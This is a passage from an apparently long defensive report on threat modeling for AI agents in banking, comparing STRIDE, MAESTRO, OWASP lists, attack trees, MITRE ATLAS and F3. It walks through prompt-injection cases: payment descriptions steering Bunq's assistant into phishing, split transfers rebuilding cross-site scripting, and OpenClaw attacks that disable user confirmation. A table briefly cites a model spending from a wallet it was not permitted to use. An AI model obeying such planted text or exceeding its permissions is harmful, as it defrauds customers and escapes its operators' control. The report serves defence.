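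1. A payer anywhere sends a transfer with an amount and a description, and Bunq stores both among the customer's transactions.
2. The customer logs in and types a question.
3. The assistant fetches the relevant transactions and puts them into the model's context beside the question.
4. The model writes an answer, and the app displays it.

Each of these flows crosses a trust boundary. Asking the six STRIDE questions at the point where the transfer enters the bank's records reveals nothing that explains the attack. The payer can use a real account in their own name. Nobody alters the transfer on its way, and the bank can trace who sent it. The payer sees none of the customer's data, and a two-cent transfer will not overload the system. Every payer is allowed to write a description.

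The customer's question is not suspicious either, because it comes from a genuine customer using a genuine account. A team that thinks of injection as something a user types would filter the question and miss the injection.

The flaw appears where the stored transactions enter the model's context.

| Question | Answer at this crossing | Exposes the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | The record really comes from the bank's database | No |
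| Tampering | The description is exactly what the payer wrote | Not on the usual reading |
| Repudiation | The bank knows which account sent the money | No |
| Information disclosure | The customer is entitled to see all these records | No |
| Denial of service | One more transaction slows nothing down | No |
| Elevation of privilege | A payer who may only write a note can steer an assistant that speaks for the bank | Yes |

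Under a broad definition, this could also count as tampering, because the payer changes the text that directs the model. But a reviewer who checks for tampering in the usual way, by looking at database permissions, will find nothing wrong and miss the attack.

The attack results in spoofing at the last trust boundary, between the model's answer and the customer's screen, where someone other than the bank is speaking as the bank. The usual defence against phishing, teaching customers to trust only messages in the official app, makes them more likely to believe this message because it appears there. The message can also mention real transactions, which makes it more convincing than an email from a stranger.

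All this is easy to see now that Blue41 has pointed it out. The exercise shows that STRIDE can describe the flaw, but not that a team using STRIDE would have caught it. That depends largely on whether the team draws the third boundary. Bunq owns the database and runs the assistant, so a team could naturally put both in one box labelled "bank" and not question the data flow between them. The team would see the boundary only if it grouped data by who wrote it instead of who stores it.

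The same point explains why Bunq's filters did not stop the attack. Vissers and Van hamme report that such filters catch crude injections with high confidence, but that a careful one is hard to tell from ordinary transaction data. The filter checks only the text, which is harmless until it reaches a model that can address the customer in the bank's name. The remedies that Blue41 discussed with Bunq therefore apply where data crosses a trust boundary. The assistant can leave out descriptions it does not need, keep data separate from instructions, and include fewer outbound links in its answers, while monitoring can flag answers that don't fit the usual pattern.

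A diagram like this one goes out of date quickly. Kleppe told The Stack, a technology news site, in an article produced with Amazon's cloud business, that Bunq had rebuilt Finn's architecture three times. Finn now runs inside the core banking software and can authenticate as the customer and act on their behalf. That adds an arrow from the assistant to the functions that carry out instructions. Elevation of privilege at the third crossing could then let an attacker do more than produce a false message, depending on which actions Bunq allows.

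The Stack also describes a specialist agent that searches for a missing payment and gives the coordinator a short summary, mainly to save cost. The summary can be unsafe even though one of the bank's own agents wrote it, because the specialist has read the payer's text. If that text steers the specialist, the coordinator receives the attacker's words in what looks like an internal message. Defenders therefore need to ask the same questions about the arrow between these two agents as about the other arrows.

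### The same field at another bank

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports a flaw that the firm found, as a customer, in the assistant of an unnamed business bank. The entry point was again the payment reference, but the weakness was at the last trust boundary, where the bank's web app treated parts of the assistant's answer as code. In this kind of attack, known as cross-site scripting, a page runs a program that an attacker has hidden in its text, with all the rights of the person who is logged in.

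Payment references are normally poorly suited to carrying web code, because European transfers limit them to 140 characters and exclude the symbols that such code needs. The testers bypassed both limits by splitting the text over two one-cent transfers and having the assistant rebuild the forbidden symbols. The symbol restriction had protected conventional banking pages, but it stopped working once a language model processed the references before they were displayed. The test program retrieved only the user's own email address, but according to Positive Security, multi-factor authentication was the only remaining barrier to emptying the account.

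The evidence for the transfer route is incomplete. The testers did not want to send many suspicious payments through live systems, so in the recorded demonstration the customer's question repeated some of the instructions. They also delivered the attack through an invoice with white text on a white background.

The bank at first classed the flaw as one that users could exploit only against themselves. This was a data-flow mistake, because the user is not the only person who can supply text to the assistant. The bank then deployed a fix two days after the report, and the app now seems to display the assistant's answers as plain text. That would not stop Blue41's attack, because a phishing message also works in plain text. The two banks had the same untrusted field but needed different repairs, so "prompt injection through payment references" is too broad an entry for a threat model.

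### Frameworks made for agents

MAESTRO, which Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is an attempt to fill the gaps he sees in STRIDE and PASTA. The name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome. It divides an agent system into seven layers, to which the following list adds financial examples:

1. Foundation models are the AI models at the core. A hidden trigger could make one approve any invoice that contains a certain phrase.
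2. Data operations cover the databases and retrieval systems that supply the model, including Bunq's transaction descriptions.
3. Agent frameworks are the toolkits from which developers build agents. A malicious update could change account numbers.
4. Deployment and infrastructure means the servers. An intruder there could copy an agent's credentials.
5. Evaluation and observability covers tests and logs. A thief who corrupts the logs can hide fraudulent payments.
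6. Security and compliance cuts across the other layers and includes AI agents that do security work. A launderer could poison the data of an agent that looks for laundering.
7. The agent ecosystem is where agents meet customers, businesses and one another. A false agent could pose as a well-known shop's.

The team assigns each part of its system to a layer, goes through Huang's list of threats for that layer, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example of a cross-layer attack, an attacker breaks into the server (layer 4) and writes false records into the agent's data store (layer 2), which corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1). The team then rates the threats, plans safeguards and continues to monitor the system.

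MAESTRO helps teams remember parts they would otherwise forget, such as the logs, but it is less helpful for finding the Bunq flaw. Huang leaves prompt injection out of the lists for the seven layers and includes it only in a later catalogue of designs, as a threat to open-ended conversational agents. The nearest entry under data operations concerns malicious data in a retrieval system. A team could take this to mean break-ins, confirm that nobody has broken into the transaction database, and mark the layer as checked.

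OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of the most serious risks to web applications, maintains two lists for agents. The longer one, *Agentic AI* (2025), is a reference work on threats and mitigations. It first appeared in February 2025, and the current edition, version 1.1, dates from December of that year. The Bunq attack requires two of the listed threats, which *Agent Security*, a review of the list, describes as the manipulation of an agent's goals (T6) and the manipulation of the people who trust the agent (T15).

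Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the shorter list, a top ten, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025. The financial examples in the table are invented, except those from Bunq and OpenAI, and the last column gives the closest STRIDE category.

| OWASP risk | Financial example | Closest STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | A payment description turns a summary of spending into a phishing message (Bunq) | Elevation of privilege |
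| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | A customer talks an assistant into using its refund tool five times for one purchase | Elevation of privilege |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | An agent keeps a customer's login and uses it for someone else's request | Spoofing, elevation of privilege |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A currency-conversion plug-in changes the recipient | Tampering |
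| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | A spreadsheet makes an analyst's agent run a program | Elevation of privilege |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | An agent remembers a thief's account as the plumber's | Tampering |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message from the fraud-checking agent clears a payment | Spoofing, tampering |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One wrong price sets off a chain of sales by several trading agents | None that fits well |
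| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A customer enters a password because the bank's assistant asked for it (Bunq) | Spoofing |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | A model pays its costs from a wallet it had no permission to use (OpenAI) | Elevation of privilege, though without an attacker |

Some of these placements are debatable, but eight of the ten risks fit fairly easily into a category from 1999. The OWASP list mostly adds knowledge of how the old threats arise in agents. For example, a newcomer would learn from the name "memory and context poisoning", but not from "elevation of privilege", that a memory file or a payment description can change what an agent does.

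### Asking about every pair of layers

Teams using MAESTRO look for attacks that cross layers, but the framework doesn't specify how to search for them. Mao and colleagues searched more systematically. They listed the main layers of an autonomous financial agent, including reasoning, tools, custody of keys, communication between agents, settlement, price feeds, identity and compliance. For each ordered pair of layers (*Lᵢ*, *Lⱼ*), they asked whether compromising *Lᵢ* could cause harm in *Lⱼ* while bypassing *Lⱼ*'s defences. Those eight layers alone give 8 × 7 = 56 pairs. They then kept the routes with direct evidence and merged recurring ones that had no name, which left twelve.

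The order within a pair matters. A false price from a tool can mislead the agent's reasoning, and faulty reasoning can lead the agent to misuse a sound tool. These problems need different safeguards. The condition about bypassing defences matters even more. Suppose the agent makes a correct decision, but a payment tool swaps the recipient's account number before the payment is signed. The settlement system finds the signature valid and sends the money. The signature check worked as designed but missed the swap, because it relies on the assumption that a signed payment matches the agent's decision.

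| Route | What happens | Mao and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to transaction | Planted text triggers a signed payment | Among the most immediate |
| Tool to reasoning | False data from a tool leads to a bad decision | Among the most immediate |
| Tool to transaction | A tool alters the payment after a correct decision | Among the most immediate |
| Supply chain to integrity | A backdoored plug-in silently alters transactions | Among the most immediate |
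| Collusion to escrow | Colluding evaluators release money held until delivery | Slower, often harder to detect |
| Oracle to position | Small errors in a price feed gradually shift a portfolio | Slower, often harder to detect |
| Negotiation to compliance | Agents split payments to stay under reporting thresholds | Slower, often harder to detect |
| Prompt to key | Planted text gets past the boundary that protects the signing key | Not ranked |
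| Agent to market | A counterparty exploits a model's biases in negotiation | Not ranked |
| Identity to market | False identities earn trust, then manipulate a market | Not ranked |
| Model to authorisation | A backdoor in the model defeats the check on spending | Speculative |
| Regulation to integrity | A gap in the rules makes laundering possible | Speculative |

The routes are worth separating because they can need different defences. On the route from tool to reasoning, comparing several price sources protects against false data. This doesn't help on the route from tool to transaction, where a tool changes the payment after the agent has decided on it. To catch that change, the bank has to check that the payment it is about to send matches the agent's decision.

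Mao and colleagues tested whether two coders would sort the evidence in the same way. Both coders named a starting layer and a target layer for 17 of 30 sampled entries. Their agreement on these pairs was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.871 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the coders left at least one label blank on each of the other 13 entries, and agreement on labels cannot show that the twelve routes are complete.

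They are not complete for a bank like Bunq. None of the twelve ends with a deceived customer, because the customer is not one of the layers. The omission makes sense given the researchers' interest in agents that act without people. But the method can only find harm in places that somebody has listed, so a bank that uses it should add its customers and its support staff as separate layers.

### Is STRIDE inadequate for agents?

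Huang argues that STRIDE needs significant additions before it works for agents. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, who reviews the security of such systems for companies, reports that architects who apply it keep producing incomplete results. Put together, their case runs as follows:

1. People who use STRIDE examine one component or data flow at a time.
2. Attacks on agents are chains, and every link can be something the system permits.
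3. Text can carry an attacker's purpose from one step or session to the next, and STRIDE has no category for that.
4. STRIDE also leaves out attacks on machine learning, the unpredictable behaviour of autonomous agents, and the effects of many agents interacting.
5. A team that relies on STRIDE will therefore miss important attacks on agents.

Schneider supports the first two premises with an imagined review of an office assistant in which every component passes. The mailbox has proper authentication, the retrieval system filters its inputs, only authorised staff can change the model's instructions, and each tool checks permissions. The design could still be open to an attack like EchoLeak, which exploited a critical flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. That attack needed no click from the victim, and every step used the system as intended.

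This is a convincing description of how many reviews go, but it is less convincing as an objection to STRIDE, because reviewers can apply the six categories across components. Schneider concedes this, writing that an attack of this kind looks compliant if you apply STRIDE to each component but not if you apply it to the whole path. His own method first traces how hostile content moves through five zones (inputs, planning, tools, memory and communication between agents), then turns the worst paths into attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps an attack requires.

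The third premise has a similar answer. A team using STRIDE will miss the Bunq flaw if its diagram shows a transaction as a single item that moves from a database to a program. If the diagram shows the transaction's description as a separate flow from the payer to the model's context, the team will find the flaw when it asks about elevation of privilege. Likewise, an agent's memory can be drawn as a data store that outsiders can write to, which is a familiar case of tampering. The team does not need a new category, but it has to draw natural-language content as a separate flow and trace it back to its author.

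But if elevation of privilege covers every case where text steers a model, nearly every arrow into the model gets the same entry, and the category no longer helps anyone decide where to look first. A simpler check may then be more useful. Schneider borrows one from Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, which is to see whether any session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Bunq's assistant had the first two. If it could also put links to outside sites in its answers, as the remedy of constraining them suggests, it had all three, and the bank could have removed one without predicting what an attacker would write.

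Like Shostack's four questions, the defence depends on a team that already knows about prompt injection, because only such a team would draw the description of a two-cent transfer as a separate arrow. OWASP's lists supply this knowledge, which STRIDE lacks, so there is good reason to use them together. How much MAESTRO adds can partly be measured, and work on payment agents has compared it directly with STRIDE.

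The fourth premise holds only in part. Poisoning training data is tampering, and copying a model through repeated queries is information disclosure. A payment shaped to look ordinary to a fraud classifier is harder to place because the thief breaks no rule about who may send what, though it could be called spoofing. But STRIDE does not cover interactions between agents. Mao and colleagues describe trading agents built on similar models that all react to the same false news and sell at once. Each agent has permission to sell, and limits on individual agents cannot prevent the crash. A reviewer could ask the six STRIDE questions about every arrow in each agent's diagram and still find nothing wrong with the trades.

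## Following an attack from entry to stolen money: attack trees and catalogues of tactics

A bank that has examined every arrow in its diagram knows where hostile text could get in, but not whether an attacker could then steal money or whether the attempt would be worth the attacker's time. To find out, defenders trace attack paths, the ordered steps from an attacker's first access to the final harm. An attack tree lays out the steps a theft requires and lets defenders assign numbers to them. Catalogues of attackers' past behaviour supply steps that defenders might not have thought of.

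### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) starts with the example of a safe. The analyst writes the attacker's goal, opening the safe, at the top of the page and lists the ways of reaching it below: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it opens easily later. Each of these becomes a smaller goal with branches of its own.

The thief needs only one of the four, so an OR node joins them. An AND node joins steps that are all necessary. To overhear the combination, for instance, the thief must both listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the numbers aloud.

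The analyst then estimates a value for each leaf, meaning an item with nothing below it, and works upwards. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch, because a sensible thief will choose that one, and an AND node takes the total:

- *c*(OR) = min(*c₁*, …, *cₙ*)
- *c*(AND) = *c₁* + … + *cₙ*

The figure at the top of the tree is the cost of the cheapest attack. It may differ between attackers, because some can't or won't use certain branches. Bored graduate students usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone, so an analyst worried only about them can ignore those branches.

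The same arithmetic helps defenders judge what a safeguard is worth. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the safe's combination, for $20,000. If a pay rise increased the price of that bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack would be to hire thugs to threaten the person, for $60,000. Raising the price of the bribe above $60,000 therefore makes the safe no more secure.

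Schneier mentions that nodes can also have probabilities but gives no rule for combining them. The usual rule for an AND node is to multiply them, *p* = *p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*, where each *pᵢ* is the chance that step *i* works once the earlier steps have worked. At an OR node, if the attacker can try only one branch, the probability is the highest among the branches. If the attacker can try them all, it is 1 − (1 − *p₁*) × … × (1 − *pₙ*), provided that failing at one branch does not affect the others.

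An analyst who passes cost and probability up the tree separately can reach the wrong conclusion, since the cheapest branch may also be the least likely to work. If the thief wants money, it is better to calculate the expected profit of each complete path, *pV* − *c*, where *p* is the probability of success, *V* is the sum stolen and *c* is the cost of the path. A cautious thief would also subtract the chance of arrest multiplied by the loss from punishment, but a thief working from abroad may put that amount close to zero.

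### A €5,000 theft through a banking assistant

The numbers in this example are invented. A thief wants €5,000 from a customer whose banking assistant can prepare payments but cannot send them without the customer's approval. The thief hides instructions in an invoice. The theft succeeds only if three things happen, so they sit under an AND node:

1. The assistant obeys the planted text (probability 0.1).
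2. The customer approves the payment (0.2).
3. The thief cashes out the money before the bank can recall it (0.5).

The chance of success is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, so an attempt brings the thief €50 on average. Each attempt costs €20, which leaves an average profit of €30.

The bank now adds a payee check, which warns the customer when the name on the invoice does not match the name on the receiving account. Only 2% of customers still approve the payment, so the attack loses money. Then the thief uses software to write and send the invoices, which cuts the cost of an attempt to €2 and makes the attack profitable again.

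| Situation | Chance of success | Expected take | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.01 | €50 | €20 | €30 |
| Payee check added | 0.001 | €5 | €20 | −€15 |
| Thief automates the attack | 0.001 | €5 | €2 | €3 |
| Bank also caps first payments to new payees at €1,500 | 0.001 | €1.50 | €2 | −€0.50 |

An attack is profitable when *p* is greater than *c*/*V*. If each attempt costs €20, the thief breaks even by succeeding once in 250 attempts, and at €2, once in 2,500. The payee check made success ten times rarer, but automation made attempts ten times cheaper, so the thief again takes €2.50 for every euro spent. The profit per attempt is a tenth of what it was, but software can make ten times as many attempts. Unlike the payee check, the cap in the last row reduces what the thief gains from a success.

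The tree so far has one path, but a real thief would have others. Suppose the thief can also phone customers and persuade them to ignore the payee warning. A call costs €60 in labour and succeeds 1.5% of the time, so it brings in €75 on average, a profit of €15. The planted invoice was more profitable than this before the payee check, but the check makes it unprofitable, so the thief switches to phone calls and the average loss per attempt rises from €50 to €75. Customers may still be better off overall, because a thief can't phone as many people as they can email. But a bank that measured only attacks on its assistant would overestimate what the check had achieved.

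Multiplying the three probabilities also assumes that success at one step does not change the chance of success at the next. Suppose the bank estimated the 0.2 chance of approval by sending test customers ordinary false invoices. Planted text that controls the assistant can also make it describe the payment as the plumber's usual bill, and perhaps 60% of customers would approve that. The overall chance of success is then 0.03 and the expected take is €150. Customers who approve without reading may also be slow to notice that money has gone, so the thief's chance of cashing out is probably above 0.5 for those customers. The bank can avoid this error by measuring each step only in cases where the earlier steps have succeeded.

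Attempts can depend on one another too. All the bank's customers use the same assistant, so a wording that works on one customer's assistant will probably work on many. A thief who opens an account at the bank can test wordings on his own assistant and send only one that works. That raises the first probability from 0.1 towards 1 and, on the original assistant, the expected take towards €500. Sometimes the dependence helps the bank, which can block the receiving account after the first complaint and so stop later attempts.

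Calculations on an attack tree cannot account for attacks that are missing from it. Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else to add to, and repeating this over several months if necessary. He admits that the analyst may still have forgotten an attack. One remedy is to consult records of what attackers have done.

### ATT&CK and ATLAS

The best-known catalogue is ATT&CK. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, describes it as a knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques based on real-world observations. A tactic is an attacker's short-term aim, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as recording what someone types. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 edition has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for attacks on organisations' ordinary computer systems, including new techniques that target or use AI.

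ATT&CK describes the theft of money in less detail. MITRE's *Financial Theft* is a single technique, with no sub-techniques, that covers deceived payers, ransom demands and threats to publish stolen data. An investigator can use it to record that a thief took money, but not how the thief kept it.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) applies the scheme to AI systems. Version 2026.07 has sixteen tactics, fourteen of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which includes indirect access through a product that uses the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a surrogate model. Labels show whether a technique applies to predictive, generative or agentic AI, so a bank can make separate lists for its fraud classifier and its payment agent.

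MITRE added the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques for AI agents to ATLAS in September 2025, working with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a wider project has helped to produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques for ATLAS, and that releases are now monthly. Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds and two other banks contributed.

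A bank would recognise the dangers in some of the agent techniques. In AI Agent Context Poisoning, the attacker plants text in an agent's memory or current conversation. In Modify AI Agent Configuration, the attacker changes the agent's settings, for example to switch off a safeguard.

ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) give three levels:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
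- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise, meaning an attack made with the owner's permission, or in another demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The levels help a bank decide what to deal with first, but they don't measure how likely a technique is to be used. A low level may mean only that a technique leaves few traces. Version 2026.07 rates the use of journals and conference papers to plan an attack as only Feasible, although anyone can read a paper and a victim would rarely find out that the attacker had done so. A high level may rest on an incident at a company quite unlike a bank, and it may not extend to every sub-technique. Acquiring public AI artifacts, such as models and software, is rated Realized, but its sub-technique for datasets is rated only Demonstrated.

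### The Fight Fraud Framework

In April 2026, MITRE published a third catalogue, for fraud. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a knowledge base of what fraudsters do in incidents that involve computers or networks, starting with fraud against banks and their customers.

The framework, F3 for short, is meant to help teams within a bank work together as much as to inform them. Banks often divide the work between a cybersecurity team, a fraud team and an anti-money-laundering team. Trifiletti's *Banks Unite to Fight Financial Fraud with a Common Language* describes a recent scam in which criminals made their calls appear to come from Chase Bank, told people that their accounts were in danger, and persuaded them to send money through the payment service Zelle. A cybersecurity team looks for technical traces of such an attack, while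 a fraud team looks at the transactions, and they use different words for what they find. With F3, both teams can record each step under the same name.

F3 has seven tactics:

| Tactic | What the fraudster does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information for planning | Finds out which employees approve payments |
| Resource Development | Makes, buys or steals what the fraud requires | Builds a fake website |
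| Initial Access | Gains a foothold | Tricks a customer into revealing a password |
| Defense Evasion | Avoids detection | Calls from what looks like the bank's number |
| Positioning | Collects or changes data to prepare the theft | Links another account to the victim's |
| Execution | Runs malicious code or starts a fraudulent transaction | Submits a transfer |
| Monetization | Converts stolen assets into money to keep | Sends the proceeds into cryptocurrency |

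A fraud need not involve all seven tactics, and they have no fixed order. For instance, a criminal who buys a stolen login may do no reconnaissance.

MITRE took five of the tactics from ATT&CK and adapted their definitions. Positioning and Monetization are new. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) explains that ATT&CK had no place for how fraudsters prepare accounts, manipulate transactions and extract value. Unlike a spy, who may have succeeded on getting into a system, a fraudster still has to move the money. The bank also has a chance to notice the fraud during Positioning, before any money has gone. In *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework*, the security firm Blaze Infosec gives the example of someone who takes over an account through the bank's call centre, then links other accounts to it and applies for loans in the victim's name.

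Bergeron and colleagues applied four design principles when deciding what to include:

1. The institution must be able to see the effects of a technique during the incident.
2. The incident must include at least one technique that uses computers or networks, so a purely paper-based fraud does not count.
3. A technique must describe something the fraudster does, rather than a tool or an organisation.
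4. Where fraudsters do the same thing in several ways, the variants become sub-techniques. Create Fake Materials, for example, is divided into Fake Documents and Fake Website.

The visibility rule may cause problems with agents. If a customer's shopping agent runs on another company's servers and follows a planted instruction there, the bank sees only a payment with valid credentials and may have no way of tracing it to the instruction.

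F3 also has to be updated as ATT&CK, the catalogue it is based on, changes. MITRE released F3 on 9 April 2026 with Defense Evasion as one of its tactics. Nineteen days later, a new edition of ATT&CK split that tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April. A bank that uses both catalogues therefore has to translate between them. The first version of F3 also lacked recommended safeguards, which MITRE scheduled for the autumn.

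### One theft in two catalogues

The planted-invoice theft is a useful test because it begins as an attack on an AI system and ends as ordinary bank fraud. The placements below are a matter of judgement, and another analyst might move one or two of them.

| Step | ATLAS | F3 |
|---|---|---|
| The thief obtains an account to receive the money | Resource Development | Resource Development |
| The thief tries out wordings on his own assistant | AI Attack Staging | Resource Development, loosely |
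| The customer's assistant reads the invoice and obeys it | Execution, through indirect prompt injection | Initial Access, loosely |
| The assistant prepares a €5,000 payment | Execution, through the agent's tools | Positioning |
| The customer approves it | No close match | Execution |
| The thief moves the money on and withdraws it | Impact, for the loss alone | Monetization |

ATLAS describes the middle of an attack in more detail than the loss at the end. Its entry for the loss, MITRE's *Financial Harm*, groups theft, fraud, forgery and extortion together, and does not distinguish a payment the bank can still recall from one that has left the country. A bank that used only ATLAS could therefore secure its assistant but overlook the account that receives the stolen money.

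F3 has the opposite gap. The only mention of AI in the document by Bergeron and colleagues is a remark in a foreword that generative AI makes impersonation easier. A fraud team could classify the payment correctly, refund the customer and block the receiving account without asking why the assistant followed instructions in an invoice. Another such invoice would then be just as likely to work.

Neither catalogue fits the assistant well. F3's techniques describe what the fraudster does, but here the fraudster only wrote some text, and the bank's own software carried out the remaining steps. Blaze Infosec describes Positioning as often the longest phase of a fraud, which would make it a good time to catch the fraudster. But an assistant that obeys planted text can find the account, fill in the amount and present the payment for approval in a few seconds, so a control that depends on someone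 noticing suspicious preparations over several days would miss it.

Joining the two lists shows which teams have to cooperate, but an analyst still needs the tree to see which step to spend money on defending. In the invented example, every route to the €5,000 ends with the thief cashing out, whether it began with an invoice or a phone call. If the bank delays suspicious payments and cuts the probability of cashing out from 0.5 to 0.05, it reduces the invoice attack's chance of success as much as the payee check did, and also reduces the phone attack's chance tenfold.

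### Looking for steps that many attacks share

In February 2026, MITRE looked for such shared steps in attacks on OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework that can hold the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet. MITRE (2026) examined four cases from a period of ten days:

- On 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The researcher could read the passwords and keys for connected services, and by typing to the agent gained full control of the container, the sealed-off environment in which it ran.
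- On 26 January, researchers showed that a plug-in, which OpenClaw calls a skill, could carry a hidden prompt that ran programs on the user's machine. They exploited flaws in the skill registry to make the plug-in look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- On 1 February, a researcher disclosed an attack that required one click on a link. The web page changed the agent's settings, which allowed the attacker to turn off user confirmation and run commands on the computer outside the agent's protected environment.
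- On 3 February, the security firm HiddenLayer showed that instructions hidden in a web page could make the agent run a script. The script planted further instructions in the agent's future prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it orders from a remote server.

MITRE broke each case into ATLAS techniques and combined them in one graph. The most common techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, using the agent's tools, and changing the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, uses the term "chokepoints" for the techniques that attackers rely on.

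This uses "chokepoint" loosely, since a true chokepoint is a step that every path must pass through, so that blocking it stops every attack. According to MITRE's summaries, three of the four cases involve attacker-supplied prompts, but the one-click attack gets in through a web request to the agent's control software, so even perfect protection against prompt injection would not have stopped it. A step that appears often is a good place to start, but a defender still has to check which paths go around it.

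Four cases are also too few to show how often attackers use any particular technique. Researchers produced all four, and researchers tend to look where they expect to find something new. None ends with stolen money, although the attackers could have reached credentials that might have helped them steal it.

The finding about configuration is probably the most useful for financial agents. In the €5,000 example, an attacker who first switches off the customer's approval raises the second probability from 0.2 to 1 and the expected take from €50 to €250. The payee check would no longer help, since the customer would never see its warning. Ordinary software outside the model therefore needs to enforce the approval rule, so that the agent cannot change it. MITRE had found no safeguard to recommend against configuration changes at the time and listed the question as still under investigation.

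OpenClaw's developers have since combined this approach with mapping trust boundaries. Their draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* uses ATLAS with data-flow diagrams, and they invite the community to propose new threats and attack chains.

### Do old attacks anticipate new ones?

The case for relying on catalogues of past attacks is that criminals reuse methods that work, and that only a few kinds of step lie between getting into a bank and having money to spend. A new attack on a financial agent should therefore consist mostly of familiar steps, and defenders who guard those steps would stop many attacks that nobody has yet seen.

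There is good evidence that criminals reuse methods, because other criminals sell them the means. IntelFusions' *Fraud shops scatter to Telegram after big takedowns* (2026) summarises research by the security company Rapid7 on underground shops, where a beginner can buy a manual, then access to other people's email servers and computers, then the stolen data needed to cash out. When the authorities closed large marketplaces, buyers moved to smaller shops and channels on the messaging service Telegram that sold the same goods. Frauds that look different can also have the same structure. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2021) breaks dating scams into a target, a method and a cash-out, and finds the same elements in very different operations.

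This evidence is biased because the shops show what beginners buy and reveal less about people who invent their own methods. The trade also weakens the argument it supports, because a new method may become common before anyone has added it to a catalogue. For example, if someone discovers a wording that controls a popular payment agent, the same shops can sell it to thousands of buyers.

The claim that fraud has few steps depends on how finely one divides them. In the framework that preceded F3, FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing threat information, divides fraud into five phases but acknowledges that the elements of fraud can combine in nearly endless ways. Bergeron and colleagues expect F3's tactics to stay fairly stable because fraudsters' goals are unlikely to change. That is plausible, but a category as broad as Monetization will include almost any new way of cashing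 out. Its definition already mentions manipulating markets, but a bank could not learn from it how to detect someone who tricks trading agents and profits from the price movement.

A more serious objection is that F3 includes only what fraudsters have done in incidents. Bergeron and colleagues want to keep out theoretical techniques that criminals are unlikely to use because they are difficult or yield little. This filter is sensible for card fraud, which has decades of cases to draw on. Financial agents have hardly any incident history, so the same filter removes most of what defenders know about them. For example, F3 would exclude the Bunq attack, which a security firm demonstrated, until a criminal copied it.

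MITRE accepts realistic demonstrations into ATLAS as well as real attacks, so ATLAS can list a technique before anyone has lost money to it. A demonstration shows that an attack can work but is little evidence of whether criminals will use it. The expected-profit calculation can help defenders judge that. An attack that costs €2 and returns €5 deserves attention even if no criminal has tried it yet.

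The history of ATLAS offers a rough test of the whole claim. MITRE needed seven new techniques to describe the four OpenClaw cases, even though it had added techniques for agents only a few months earlier, but it needed no new tactics. Version 2026.07 gives a creation date for each of its sixteen tactics, and none is later than October 2025. The last four that MITRE added (Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Command and Control, and Lateral Movement) all correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. So ATT&CK already listed the goals that attackers of AI systems would pursue, but ATLAS lacked some of the methods they would use. The test is weak, because the analysts who sorted the new cases also maintain the categories and could stretch them to fit.

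A MITRE case study cited by Sundar, on the state-backed Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon, found that high coverage of ATT&CK techniques can hide gaps in how well defenders have implemented their protections. For example, a bank can truthfully report that it covers unauthorised payments because it checks payments that people type into its app, even though an AI assistant sends payments by a route that skips the check.

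For a financial agent, a catalogue is most reliable near the end of the attack, where the thief must still find an account, move the money and keep it, and least reliable at entry, where new techniques are still appearing. A bank can account for this in its attack tree by assuming that somebody will find a text the assistant always follows. With the payee check in place, the chance of success in the invented example becomes 1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. At €2 an attempt, the theft stays profitable unless the bank caps first payments to new payees below €200, a limit few customers paying a builder or a landlord would accept. If the bank also delays those payments, and the thief's chance of cashing out falls to 0.05, the cap can rise to just under €2,000.

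## Anticipating an attacker who adapts: game-theoretic models of fraud and market manipulation

Suppose a bank plans to block payments from new accounts above a threshold of €800, €500 or €200. A lower threshold blocks more genuine customers, and the bank puts the monthly cost of these false alarms at €5,000, €20,000 and €60,000 respectively. Last month, 100 fraudsters each tried to take €900. Any of the three thresholds would have stopped them all, so €800 looks best because it blocks the fewest genuine customers.

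Once the bank introduces a threshold, though, the fraudsters can find out where it is and pay just under it.

| Threshold | False alarms | Total cost if fraudsters still try €900 | Fraud losses if they pay just under the threshold | Total cost if they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €800 | €5,000 | €5,000 | €80,000 | €85,000 |
| €500 | €20,000 | €20,000 | €50,000 | €70,000 |
| €200 | €60,000 | €60,000 | €20,000 | €80,000 |

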